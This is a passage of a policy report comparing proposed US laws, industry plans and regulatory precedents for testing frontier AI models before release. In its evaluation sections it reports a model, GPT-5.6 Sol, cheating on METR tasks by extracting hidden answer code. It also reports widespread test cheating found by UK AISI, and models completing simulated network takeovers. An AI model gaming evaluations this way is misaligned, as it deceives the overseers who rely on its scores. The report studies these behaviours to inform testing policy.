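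Anthropic's rule on insufficient time is a useful alternative to a fixed window. OpenAI's plan lets the developer go ahead if the testers are late, whereas under Anthropic's, a developer that gave them only a few days could be in violation. But someone would have to decide how much time is enough, and an evaluator paid by the developer may hesitate to complain. Anthropic suggests pooled funding and, in high-stakes cases, assigning highly rated evaluators at random.

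Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that these ideas went far beyond what Washington was seriously considering. It expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The thresholds partly answer that charge, because the duties would apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. The drawback is that a small company with a dangerous model would be exempt.

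### Three bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to compulsory government testing. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Taking part would be enough to comply, whatever the test results. The bill sets no time limit, so the department might delay a launch for months by repeatedly asking for more material.

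Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the bill would give CAISI a statutory basis and an authorised budget of $100 million a year, about ten times its present one. CAISI would evaluate models and license private auditors.

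The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would give CAISI no right to demand a model for testing. Governments could not use information that companies shared with CAISI to regulate those companies, and CAISI could not publish it without their consent. The section establishing CAISI would expire after three years.

Obernolte followed this with the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill dated 22 July. It keeps the disclosure and audit duties but leaves out CAISI and gives oversight to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would need continuous assessment, including of internal use, by a licensed private verifier. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk and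 report at least every six months. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time, but developers would not have to delay a launch for one.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release in an emergency, if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does, by mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding.

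An order could cover particular users or uses, and would have to state what the developer must do to have it lifted. Federal officials could restrict a model on this ground only through this procedure, so the Commerce Department could no longer do so with an export-control letter, as it arguably did with Fable 5. Under the bill, the department would have had to give Anthropic its reasons in writing.

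| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Hawley–Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Public release of a most capable model | General release; also regular reviews | Supply to a third party | Supply to a third party; also regular assessments | Release outside the developer's custody |
| Notice before release | Not specified | Not specified | None; report due by release | None for each model; company registers yearly | Not specified |
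| Testing window | Set by statute, length undecided | None, but too little time is a violation | None | None | None |
| Access | CAISI tests the model | Evaluator gets models and unredacted reports | Voluntary for CAISI; auditors see company materials | Verifiers see records, staff and systems | Code, data and weights on request |
| If the testers are late | Developer may release | Release can go ahead; agency may act if time was too short | No effect on release | No effect on release | No rule |
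| Who may stop a release | Developer | Agency or court, if lawmakers choose | Court, for a breach of the act | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Nobody, if the developer cooperates |
| Updates | New test above set thresholds | New system card if abilities rise or safeguards weaken | New report after a substantial modification | Same, plus assessment on demand | No separate rule |
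| Status, December 2026 | Company proposal | Company proposal | Discussion draft | Not enacted | Not enacted |

Under both of Obernolte's texts, a new feature or the release of weights is a substantial modification if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Heron's new tools in October could therefore require a report under either text, though they might not under the state laws.

### A flaw found on day 25

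Suppose a developer has a model ready for public launch on 1 March and gives a government agency access to it that day. On 25 March, testers find a jailbreak that makes the model produce working attacks on industrial equipment. The developer can repair the safeguards by 15 April.

If the window, whose length OpenAI leaves undecided, were 30 days, CAISI would have until 30 March to test the model before the public could use it. If CAISI reported the flaw on 25 March, the developer could launch immediately without repairing it. But the developer would have to publish the finding, which would be embarrassing and might help attackers, so most companies would probably wait until 15 April for the repair. If the repaired version then needed another 30-day evaluation, the launch would slip to 15 May. A sensible statute would give CAISI a few days to check a repair instead of another 30.

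Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, if the developer had supplied everything requested, it could argue that it was complying and launch on 1 March. But if the department treated participation as incomplete until the tests ended, the developer would have to wait, with no fixed release date. Once the tests had ended, the department could not block the release over the flaw.

Under the other three plans, the developer could launch on 1 March, so the public would have had the model for 24 days when the testers found the flaw. Under Anthropic's plan, the agency might then ask a court to restrict access if an evaluator agreed that the risk was catastrophic. Under the Great American Act, CAISI would have the model only if the developer had volunteered it, and could do little more than report the flaw to the company. The attorney general could seek an injunction if the company had broken its own safety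 framework.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier that judged the risk from a jailbreak imminent and catastrophic would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the developer to block the affected requests while everyone else kept using the model. The order would lapse after 45 days unless the Secretary made it final. If the developer repaired the model and applied to have the order lifted, the Secretary would have to answer within two weeks. But many serious jailbreaks would not meet the bill's definition of catastrophe. Amazon's method for jailbreaking Fable 5 probably would not have met it, since weaker models could reproduce its results.

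OpenAI's plan is therefore the only one that reliably gives a government body time to find the flaw before launch, but it lets the developer ignore the result. The FRONTIER Act has the stronger remedy but no government test to inform it. A statute could combine that remedy with the test in OpenAI's plan.

### Whether federal law should override the states

OpenAI wants Congress to pre-empt, or override, state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes OpenAI's approach as "reverse federalism", in which the states develop a common baseline and the federal government builds on it. Anthropic opposes pre-emption unless the federal law at least matches the strongest measures in the company's own framework. Even then, Anthropic would want that law to override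 state rules only on the functions Congress had expressly taken over, and to leave claims for damages alone.

The Great American draft would override, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at developing AI models, while the FRONTIER Act's override has no expiry date. The Act would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Its definition of audits includes requirements that developers obtain approval or give access to a model as a condition of release. So California apparently could not adopt its experts' November plan for independent testing, and the Act itself would not require such tests before release.

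A good argument for a single national rule is that developers usually launch a model across the whole country at once, so a 30-day window in one state could delay it everywhere. If several states set different windows, the same model could also have to go through several sets of tests.

Khan objects that if Congress overrides state law before federal testers have methods and staff, neither system will work for a time. This could happen under the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal safety frameworks, and once the first verifier was licensed, the largest developers would have up to another year to hire one. The bill does not delay its override of state law. The word "new" might leave California's existing law in force, but the bill does not make this clear. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state duties in force until the corresponding federal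 ones begin.

### Britain's unkept promise

Britain built a capable testing institute but never gave it legal powers. Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a Financial Times conference that legislation would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. By September 2026 the government had listed no such bill.

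The voluntary agreements left the timing and extent of access open, so Parliament would have had to add much more detail to them. A law that only made them binding would give UK AISI access, but no clear right to delay a release. The institute could tell the developer on 25 March about the flaw found on day 25, but would then have to wait for the developer's decision, as it does now.

Most frontier developers are American, and they could respond to a British testing requirement by launching elsewhere first. British customers would then have to wait, while anyone abroad could still use the model against British targets. Britain could nevertheless begin with a modest access duty, since its institute already has staff and methods that CAISI would need years to build.

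### Whether a ban on early release restrains speech

The strongest legal objection in the United States is based on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraints", rules or orders that block speech before it is published. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that publication would harm national security. If releasing a model is speech, a ban on releasing it before approval could be challenged as a prior restraint.

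Courts have treated computer code as speech. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), an appeals court panel struck down a requirement that a mathematician obtain an export licence before publishing encryption source code. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so it is not a binding precedent. The decision fits a developer that wants to publish open weights for others to study better than a company that keeps its weights private and sells access, which looks more like the operator of a service.

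One reply is that a testing law regulates what a model does, regardless of any ideas it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs contained speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the law was aimed at the program's function. People can read source code, but they can learn almost nothing from reading a model's weights, which are billions of numbers.

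This reply works well for a model that can break into a computer network by itself, but less well for biological weapons, where the danger may lie in the information the model gives its user. An official who blocks a release because of what the model might tell people is judging content, and courts examine such decisions most strictly. Courts have also not settled whether a model's answers are protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

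Defenders of a testing law can also point to its procedure. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required such a board, within a short, fixed period, either to license the film or to go to court and prove its case. OpenAI's deadline and Anthropic's option of making the agency sue both fit this model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets no time limit, which leaves it more open to challenge. The FRONTIER Act gives the developer a hearing at which the government bears the burden of proof, but for up to 45 days it lets courts hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order.

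Even a short standstill with no power to refuse release would cause a delay, and delay matters in this area of law. The newspapers in the Pentagon Papers case lost about two weeks, which some justices thought was too long. In 1979, however, a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. The episode suggests that a court might accept a restraint when the danger is grave and specific, but that the restraint is no longer justified once the same knowledge is available elsewhere. Officials would have the same problem if an open-weight model had the same abilities as the model they wanted to delay.

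Model weights and code are trade secrets, so a duty to hand them over raises a separate question about property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker could not claim compensation if it had submitted secret data knowing how the government might use it. A testing statute should therefore specify in advance who may see a model and for what purpose. Publication requirements can also raise free-speech problems, though courts accept required factual statements about a product more readily than required opinions. A developer would therefore have more trouble challenging a duty to publish CAISI's test results than a duty to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

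## Waiting periods in medicine, chemicals and merger control

The deadlines in these plans are untested, but American regulators have decades of experience with waiting periods for medicines, industrial chemicals and company mergers. The three regimes differ most in what happens when the agency runs out of time. If a review is unfinished at the deadline, a new medicine stays off the market but a merger can go ahead. A company used to be able to start producing a new chemical if the agency had not acted by the deadline, but since Congress changed the rule in 2016, it has had to wait for a decision.

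### Medicines: a deadline without automatic approval

A company may sell a new drug in the United States only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The company tests the drug in the laboratory, on animals and then on people, which usually takes years. FDA staff review the company's results rather than repeating the tests, and decide whether the drug is safe and effective enough for its intended use.

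Under a 1938 American law, a new drug was generally deemed cleared for sale if the FDA had not objected within 60 days. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She doubted the safety data and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day period each time. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. An overworked reviewer could have let it onto the American market by doing nothing. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve every new drug before its sale.

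The new system had no effective deadline, and critics complained for years that reviews were too slow. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted targets for reviewing 90 percent of applications within six months for priority drugs (those offering a significant improvement over existing treatments) and within 12 months, later ten, for most others. A drug isn't approved automatically when the FDA misses a target, but a miss could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

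The deadlines also changed when the FDA approved drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, it estimated the rate at which the FDA approved drugs that were still waiting. Under the six-month deadline, the rate for priority drugs in month six was about eight times the rate in month four and twelve times the rate in month eight. There was no such peak before the deadlines.

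Drugs approved in this rush may be less safe. In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA could not reproduce the numbers and prepared a detailed letter to the journal, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, said that the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, there were few other drugs to compare them with.

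Carpenter later acknowledged mistakes in the data, but said the FDA's records also contained errors and the conclusion still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that, in the corrected figures, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 percent chance of a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the result.

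The 2012 study repeated the comparison with 337 drugs. For those approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent safety label, were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, objected that the data set contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship. Nardinelli had already disputed the 2008 results.

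Other researchers have since found similar associations. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that safety events were 1.9 times as frequent among those approved near a deadline (abstract reproduced on katheride's *Hot Topics*, a medical library's blog). Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved at those times were associated with more hospitalisations and deaths.

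These studies do not prove that haste caused the harm. Reviewers may use all the time before the deadline when a drug's evidence is doubtful, and such drugs might have caused more safety problems whenever the FDA approved them. In Downing's data, drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later safety events of drugs with longer reviews, so a quick decision does not in itself suggest a poor review. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the harm may arise at the end of the review, when officials have too little time to settle the warnings on a drug's label and the plan for managing its risks. An AI testing body could face the same pressure in the last days of a testing window, when it has to write up its findings and check the developer's fixes. A statute could reserve the final week for that work.

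Even a long review leaves many risks to be found later. Of Downing's 222 medicines, 71 (32 percent) had a safety event after approval. There were 61 new boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The median time to a drug's first event was 4.2 years. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals had involved fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less, according to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*. A side effect that harms 3 in 1,000 patients has about a 5 percent chance of never appearing in a trial of 1,000 people (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), but it would harm about 3,000 people among a million users.

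A 2007 law gave the FDA stronger powers over drugs already on sale, including closer safety surveillance and new requirements for clinical studies. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, compared drugs approved before and after it took effect. The FDA took a safety action within five years for 20.7 percent of the earlier group and 14.4 percent of the later one, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the drugs that had an action in that time, the median time to action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The drop is consistent with faster detection of problems, but the study could not show that the law caused it.

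AI testers, like people who run drug trials, observe a product briefly and with few users, so they too will miss rare problems. But a drug stays the same for the years it takes to discover a side effect, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months. If the law required regulators to wait four years for evidence about Heron, the imagined model, they would learn about a product nobody used any more. Drug reviewers can also rely on controlled trials with agreed measures of success, which AI testing mostly lacks.

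The closest medical parallel to an AI capability test may be accelerated approval, under which the FDA accepts a surrogate measure, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. More than one in ten new drugs have taken this route since 1992, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. In Downing's data, these drugs had 2.2 times the rate of later safety events. A model's score on hacking puzzles is also a surrogate, because officials want to know how much damage the model could help someone do.

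Most AI models are easier to recall than medicines. A company withdrawing a drug has to reach pharmacies and patients, some of whom may depend on it. A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A long review before launch is therefore less necessary for a hosted model than for a drug, unless someone could use the model to cause great harm in the first few days.

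### Chemicals: from silence to a required decision

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes or imports a new chemical, and the agency has 90 days to review the notice. Bloomberg Environment explains that before 2016, if the EPA raised no issue and took no action in that time, it dropped the case and the company could go ahead. The old rule therefore combined a duty to notify and a duty to wait with deemed clearance, meaning that the agency's silence counted as approval.

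Companies did not have to run toxicity tests before sending the notice, so the EPA often had to predict a chemical's effects from those of similar substances. When the agency dropped a case, outsiders could not tell whether its staff had found the chemical harmless or had lacked the information to object. But the company knew when it could start production, and the agency could focus on the chemicals that worried its staff.

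The Lautenberg Act, which took effect on 22 June 2016, required the EPA to make a formal decision on the risk of every new chemical. About 115 valid submissions were then within their 90-day review period, and the EPA (2016) reported that it had reviewed them again and decided all of them by day 90. In other cases, companies had agreed to suspend the review period while officials drafted or negotiated orders, so a case could take much longer than 90 days without officially being late.

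The EPA soon fell far behind. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found in February 2023 that of the reviews the agency completed between 2017 and 2022, it had typically finished less than 10 percent within 90 days. The law allows an extension to 180 days, according to *New Chemicals Analysis* by the American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, but many cases have taken longer. A later count by the council found that 416 of 453 chemicals under review had passed the 90-day limit and that 307 had waited more than a year.

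The industry's count makes a typical review look slower than it is, because slow cases stay in the queue longer. GAO's figure avoids this problem because it covers completed reviews, and it still shows that the deadline had little effect. When the EPA misses the deadline, it generally has to refund the company's fee, but the company must keep waiting.

The EPA blamed its chemical review delays on a shortage of staff and money. Borst (2025) reports in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* that GAO sided with the manufacturers, putting more weight on the lack of a standardised review process. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) called for a systematic way to manage and assess the programme's performance. Both explanations can be true, since a small staff loses more time when each reviewer works differently.

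The FDA also has to decide on every drug, yet it meets most of its deadlines, so the duty to decide does not by itself explain the EPA's backlog. The FDA had far more help. Its drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to Carpenter and colleagues, and it stood to lose fees if it missed deadlines. It also receives complete trial results and handles far fewer new products. Congress gave the EPA a harder task without making sure it could do the work in time.

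A body such as CAISI, like the EPA, would have few staff and unsettled test methods. If a law required it to clear every model before release, a similar queue could form. Few companies make frontier models, so the queue might stay short at first, but it would grow quickly if each new tool or round of training required another decision.

Delay also harms an AI developer more than a chemical manufacturer. A useful chemical can sell unchanged for decades, so a year's wait is a small part of its commercial life. If Heron's developer submitted the model on 17 May, when it was ready for staff, a 180-day review would end on 13 November, three months after the planned launch. After a year in the queue, Heron would probably be out of date. The comparison with chemicals works best for open weights, because nobody can retrieve them after release, just as nobody can retrieve a persistent chemical once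 it has spread through soil and water.

### Mergers: a short wait for most, a longer one for a few

Merger regulators manage their queue of cases by examining most of them only briefly. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and usually wait 30 days before completing it. Officials use this time to look for signs that the deal would reduce competition. If they find none, they can let the period run out or end it early.

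If officials have serious doubts, they send a "second request", a long demand for documents and data. The companies can take several months to substantially comply, and must then wait another 30 days before closing the deal. In recent years the agencies have sent second requests in about 2 percent of reported deals. To block a merger after that, the government has to go to court and show that the deal is likely to harm competition.

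The waiting period in this second stage starts only when the companies have supplied the material, so they have a strong reason to answer quickly and fully. An AI law could copy this rule by starting the testing period when testers receive a working model, so that they would not lose testing time to faults like those in the early version of OpenAI's o1.

Companies and officials often extend the deadlines by agreement. A buyer can withdraw its notice and refile it, which gives the agency another 30 days and may avoid a second request. In difficult cases, companies often promise not to complete the deal until some time after the legal waiting period ends. Both sides are flexible because they know that the government could otherwise sue.

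Regulators can still challenge a merger after the waiting period ends. In August 2021, during a surge of filings, the FTC began warning some companies that it was still investigating their deals and that they would complete them at their own risk. Deemed clearance therefore stopped an overloaded agency from holding up deals but left it free to challenge them later. Challenging a completed deal is difficult, however. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued in 2020 to undo the purchase, and lost in court in November 2025.

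If the law applied the merger-control approach to Heron, the developer would hand over the model on 10 July, 30 days before the public launch. If early tests showed nothing alarming, the launch would go ahead on 9 August. If testers found signs of a dangerous ability, they could demand a helpful-only version and further technical help. If the developer supplied everything by 23 August, it would have to wait until 22 September to launch, and the authority would have to go to court to delay the release further.

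This arrangement would focus testers' time where it was most useful, but only if they could tell within the first 30 days which models needed a closer look. In a merger, the companies' sales figures and internal documents usually contain good clues from the start, and economists have well-established methods for measuring market concentration. But a model's dangerous abilities may appear only after weeks of elicitation, as some of GPT-4's did.

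Few mergers receive a second request, because most raise no concern about competition. A law on frontier models would apply only to the most capable ones, so a much larger share might need this second, longer review. Officials could still limit that review to a particular danger, such as cyber attacks.

A merger also stays much the same during the review, while a developer may want to retrain its model every week. If testers restarted the review after every change, it might never end, but if they ignored the changes, they could approve a version the developer had already replaced. Undoing a completed merger is harder than withdrawing a hosted model, because the companies combine their staff, factories and customers. But a harmful merger that regulators miss usually does its damage over years, through higher prices or weaker products, whereas an attacker could use a model on the day it launched.

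## What testers can find before release and after it

The length of a testing window should depend partly on how long the tests take. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, estimates how long three tiers of testing take. The first uses automated tests, the second adds manual elicitation, and the third relies on extensive work by experts. The institute described these tiers as an ideal it was still working towards, so the estimates are a rough guide.

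### The steps of an evaluation

The table gives the institute's estimates, with examples from earlier cases where it offered none.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Setting up access | No estimate; faults in an early version of o1 took up part of the access period |
| Automated tests | A few days |
| Checking and reporting those results | Brings the total to one to two weeks |
| Elicitation by hand, with some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
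| Long agent tasks | Depends on how much computation the testers allow |
| Full expert red-teaming | Several weeks |
| Retesting after a repair | No estimate; the repair and retest of Claude Fable 5 took under three weeks |

Testers can do much of the preparation before they receive a model. UK AISI designs its tests and drafts its report in advance, including the kinds of claim it expects to make. Once access begins, staff still have to connect the model to their software and check that it can use the tools.

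Automated tests cover many subjects quickly because software grades the answers, but checking the results can take longer than running the tests. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that a pass rate does not show how a model succeeded, and that faults in the test software can distort that rate. Staff therefore also read transcripts, the records of what the model did. When Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had reached real systems during tests, its first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. This was far more than people could read, so the company had Claude review them.

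Elicitation takes longer because staff have to adapt their methods to each model. They tune the model on one set of tasks and score it on another, since tuning it on the scored tasks would make it look more capable than it is.

The time needed to test a model on long agent tasks depends on how many tokens (words or parts of words) testers let it process. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours and that no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. When the institute raised the limit on its narrower cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the strongest models could complete 80 percent of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Testers who cut a run short to meet a deadline may therefore underestimate what the model can do. On a set of healthcare tasks, however, every model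 stopped improving within its usual token limit.

In full expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model in a more open-ended way. Because this takes a lot of labour, UK AISI usually tries each scenario only once, so a failure may be due to chance. This tier can also include uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

How long a retest takes depends on how the developer fixed the problem. If the developer only added a filter, testers can repeat the attack and check that ordinary requests still work. If the developer retrained the model, the model's abilities may have changed, and testers may have to repeat many of the earlier tests.

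Under UK AISI's scheme, a worrying result in one tier of testing leads to the next. The first two tiers together take two to four weeks. A 30-day window, or the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, would cover both but often leave too little time for the third. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside evaluators at most two to three weeks of continuous access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

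If the authority received Heron, the imagined model, on 29 May, it would finish the first two tiers between 12 and 26 June. The experts would then have two to sixteen days before the partners received the model on 28 June. The authority could run the tiers at the same time, but then the experts would start without knowing which abilities most needed their attention. If it skipped the later tiers whenever the automated tests looked reassuring, it might miss dangers that only experts would find. UK AISI says it does not yet know how far it can rely on the quicker tests.

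### A toy model of the search

A toy model with invented numbers shows what extra time might be worth. Suppose that an AI model has one serious flaw and that each hour of testing has the same small chance of exposing it. If finding the flaw takes *H* hours on average, the probability of finding it within *h* hours is:

1 − exp(−*h*/*H*)

The table assumes that each tester works eight hours a day. It compares a flaw that takes 200 hours to find on average with one that takes 2,000.

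| Who looks for the flaw | Hours spent | Chance of finding it if *H* = 200 | Chance of finding it if *H* = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four testers for 5 working days | 160 | 55% | 8% |
| Four testers for 20 working days | 640 | 96% | 27% |
| 1,000 outside users for one hour each | 1,000 | 99% | 39% |

For the easier flaw, the first week of testing gives a 55 percent chance of success. The second week adds 25 percentage points, and the third and fourth together add only about 16. For the harder flaw, four testers would need about 187 working days to reach a 95 percent chance, which is longer than any window lawmakers have proposed. Hiring more testers would help as much as extending the window, because the formula depends only on total hours.

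The users in the last row could spend their thousand hours in a single day. A popular model has far more than a thousand users, so someone would probably find even the harder flaw soon after launch.

The toy model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- An expert with a version without safeguards may find in an hour what an ordinary user would never find. Most users are not looking for flaws at all.
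- A user who finds a flaw may not report it, and a criminal has good reason to keep it secret.
- Hours are not independent. A team can spend weeks on similar attacks and miss a different kind, as the testers of Claude Fable 5 apparently did with the method that Amazon's researchers found.
- Setting up access takes time. If it took two of the first five days, the chance of finding the easier flaw would fall from 55 to 38 percent.
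- A model may have many flaws. If it had ten independent ones, each with *H* = 200, four testers would have about a 66 percent chance of finding all of them in 20 days.

The value of *H* also depends on the developer. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that safeguards are improving but protection still varies between companies, although the institute's red-teamers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A statute that set the same number of testing days for every model would therefore provide more assurance about some models than about others.

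### Different versions and different ways of scoring

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before the model's limited release and published the results in April 2026. One test was the 20-hour simulated attack, a sequence of 32 steps from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

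The institute then received a newer checkpoint, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. With samples this small, two equally capable checkpoints would differ by at least this much by chance about 37 percent of the time. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that simulation before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

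Neither result shows that Mythos could break into a well-defended company. The simulated networks had no staff defending them, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. But the April result was out of date within weeks, even though the model's name had not changed. UK AISI once considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar "proxy" version to leave less work for the weeks before launch. The Mythos results show the risk of that approach, since testers would have to prove that the two versions were similar enough.

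Progress across the industry also makes tests outdated. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or increasing almost sixfold in a year. By May, Mythos could complete all six of the institute's longest narrow tasks every time. Unless testers spend much of the year building harder tests, a longer testing window will only let them repeat easy ones.

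How testers score a result can matter as much as which version they test. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. Sol often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

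METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- When it counted cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- When it discarded the attempts in which Sol cheated, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.
- When it counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far beyond the range that its tasks could measure reliably.

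METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that Sol's software skills were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The outside evaluation depended partly on the developer's evidence. More time could have helped METR write tasks that were harder to cheat on, but running the same tasks again would not have settled which figure to use.

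Cheating affects more than one model and more than one evaluator's tests. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A law that made release depend on a score would need a rule about cheating, since Sol could fall on either side of a threshold of, say, 50 hours depending on how cheating was counted.

### What only one stage can provide

Whatever the law requires, testing before release lets a developer repair a flaw before any customer can exploit it. Companies often have some time for this already, because they use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

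After release, many different people use the model for purposes that the developer and the testers did not foresee. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, therefore treats evaluation after release as a necessary complement to earlier testing. It describes a proposal by Dai and colleagues (2025) to collect individual users' reports of problems and use them together to evaluate the system. The combined reports may show that a fault that looked like an accident to one user is common.

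Outsiders also build new tools around a released model, such as software that lets it work for longer without help. UK AISI lists these tools and new jailbreak methods among the reasons to test a model again. Actual misuse can also surprise testers, who have to guess what criminals will try.

Other differences come from law or custom. Outside testers often get a version without safeguards before release, and the developer could keep that version and supply it after release too. For monitoring after release, the EU's code of practice already has signatories give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safeguards, as Charnock and colleagues point out. They also recommend stable access to a model after a newer version replaces it, so that other researchers can repeat a test.

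| What testers need | When they can usually get it | What a statute could change |
|---|---|---|
| A version without safeguards | Before release | Require the developer to supply it afterwards as well |
| Time for repairs before customers can exploit a flaw | Before release | Secure the time with a standstill duty, but not recreate it after release |
| Help from the developer's engineers | Mostly before release | Require technical help at both stages |
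| The exact version from an earlier test | Until the developer replaces it | Require the developer to keep it available |
| Evidence from varied, everyday use | After release, and partly during a staged release | Require the developer to share it, but not produce it earlier |
| Records of actual misuse | After release, and partly during a staged release | Give the authority access to the records |
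| Internal logs and monitoring systems | Rarely at either stage | Grant access at both stages |

If a statute gave the authority access, after release, to versions of a model without safeguards, one common argument for a testing window before release would no longer apply. The stronger argument, about repairs, still would. Even with a very long window, testers could not learn how the public will use a model.

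A developer could also partly make up for a short testing window by giving testers deeper access. If testers can see the probability that a model gives to each possible next token, they need fewer repeated samples to estimate how often it would produce a dangerous answer. But Charnock and colleagues add that testers usually need more time to use the extra information well.

### Models that recognise a test

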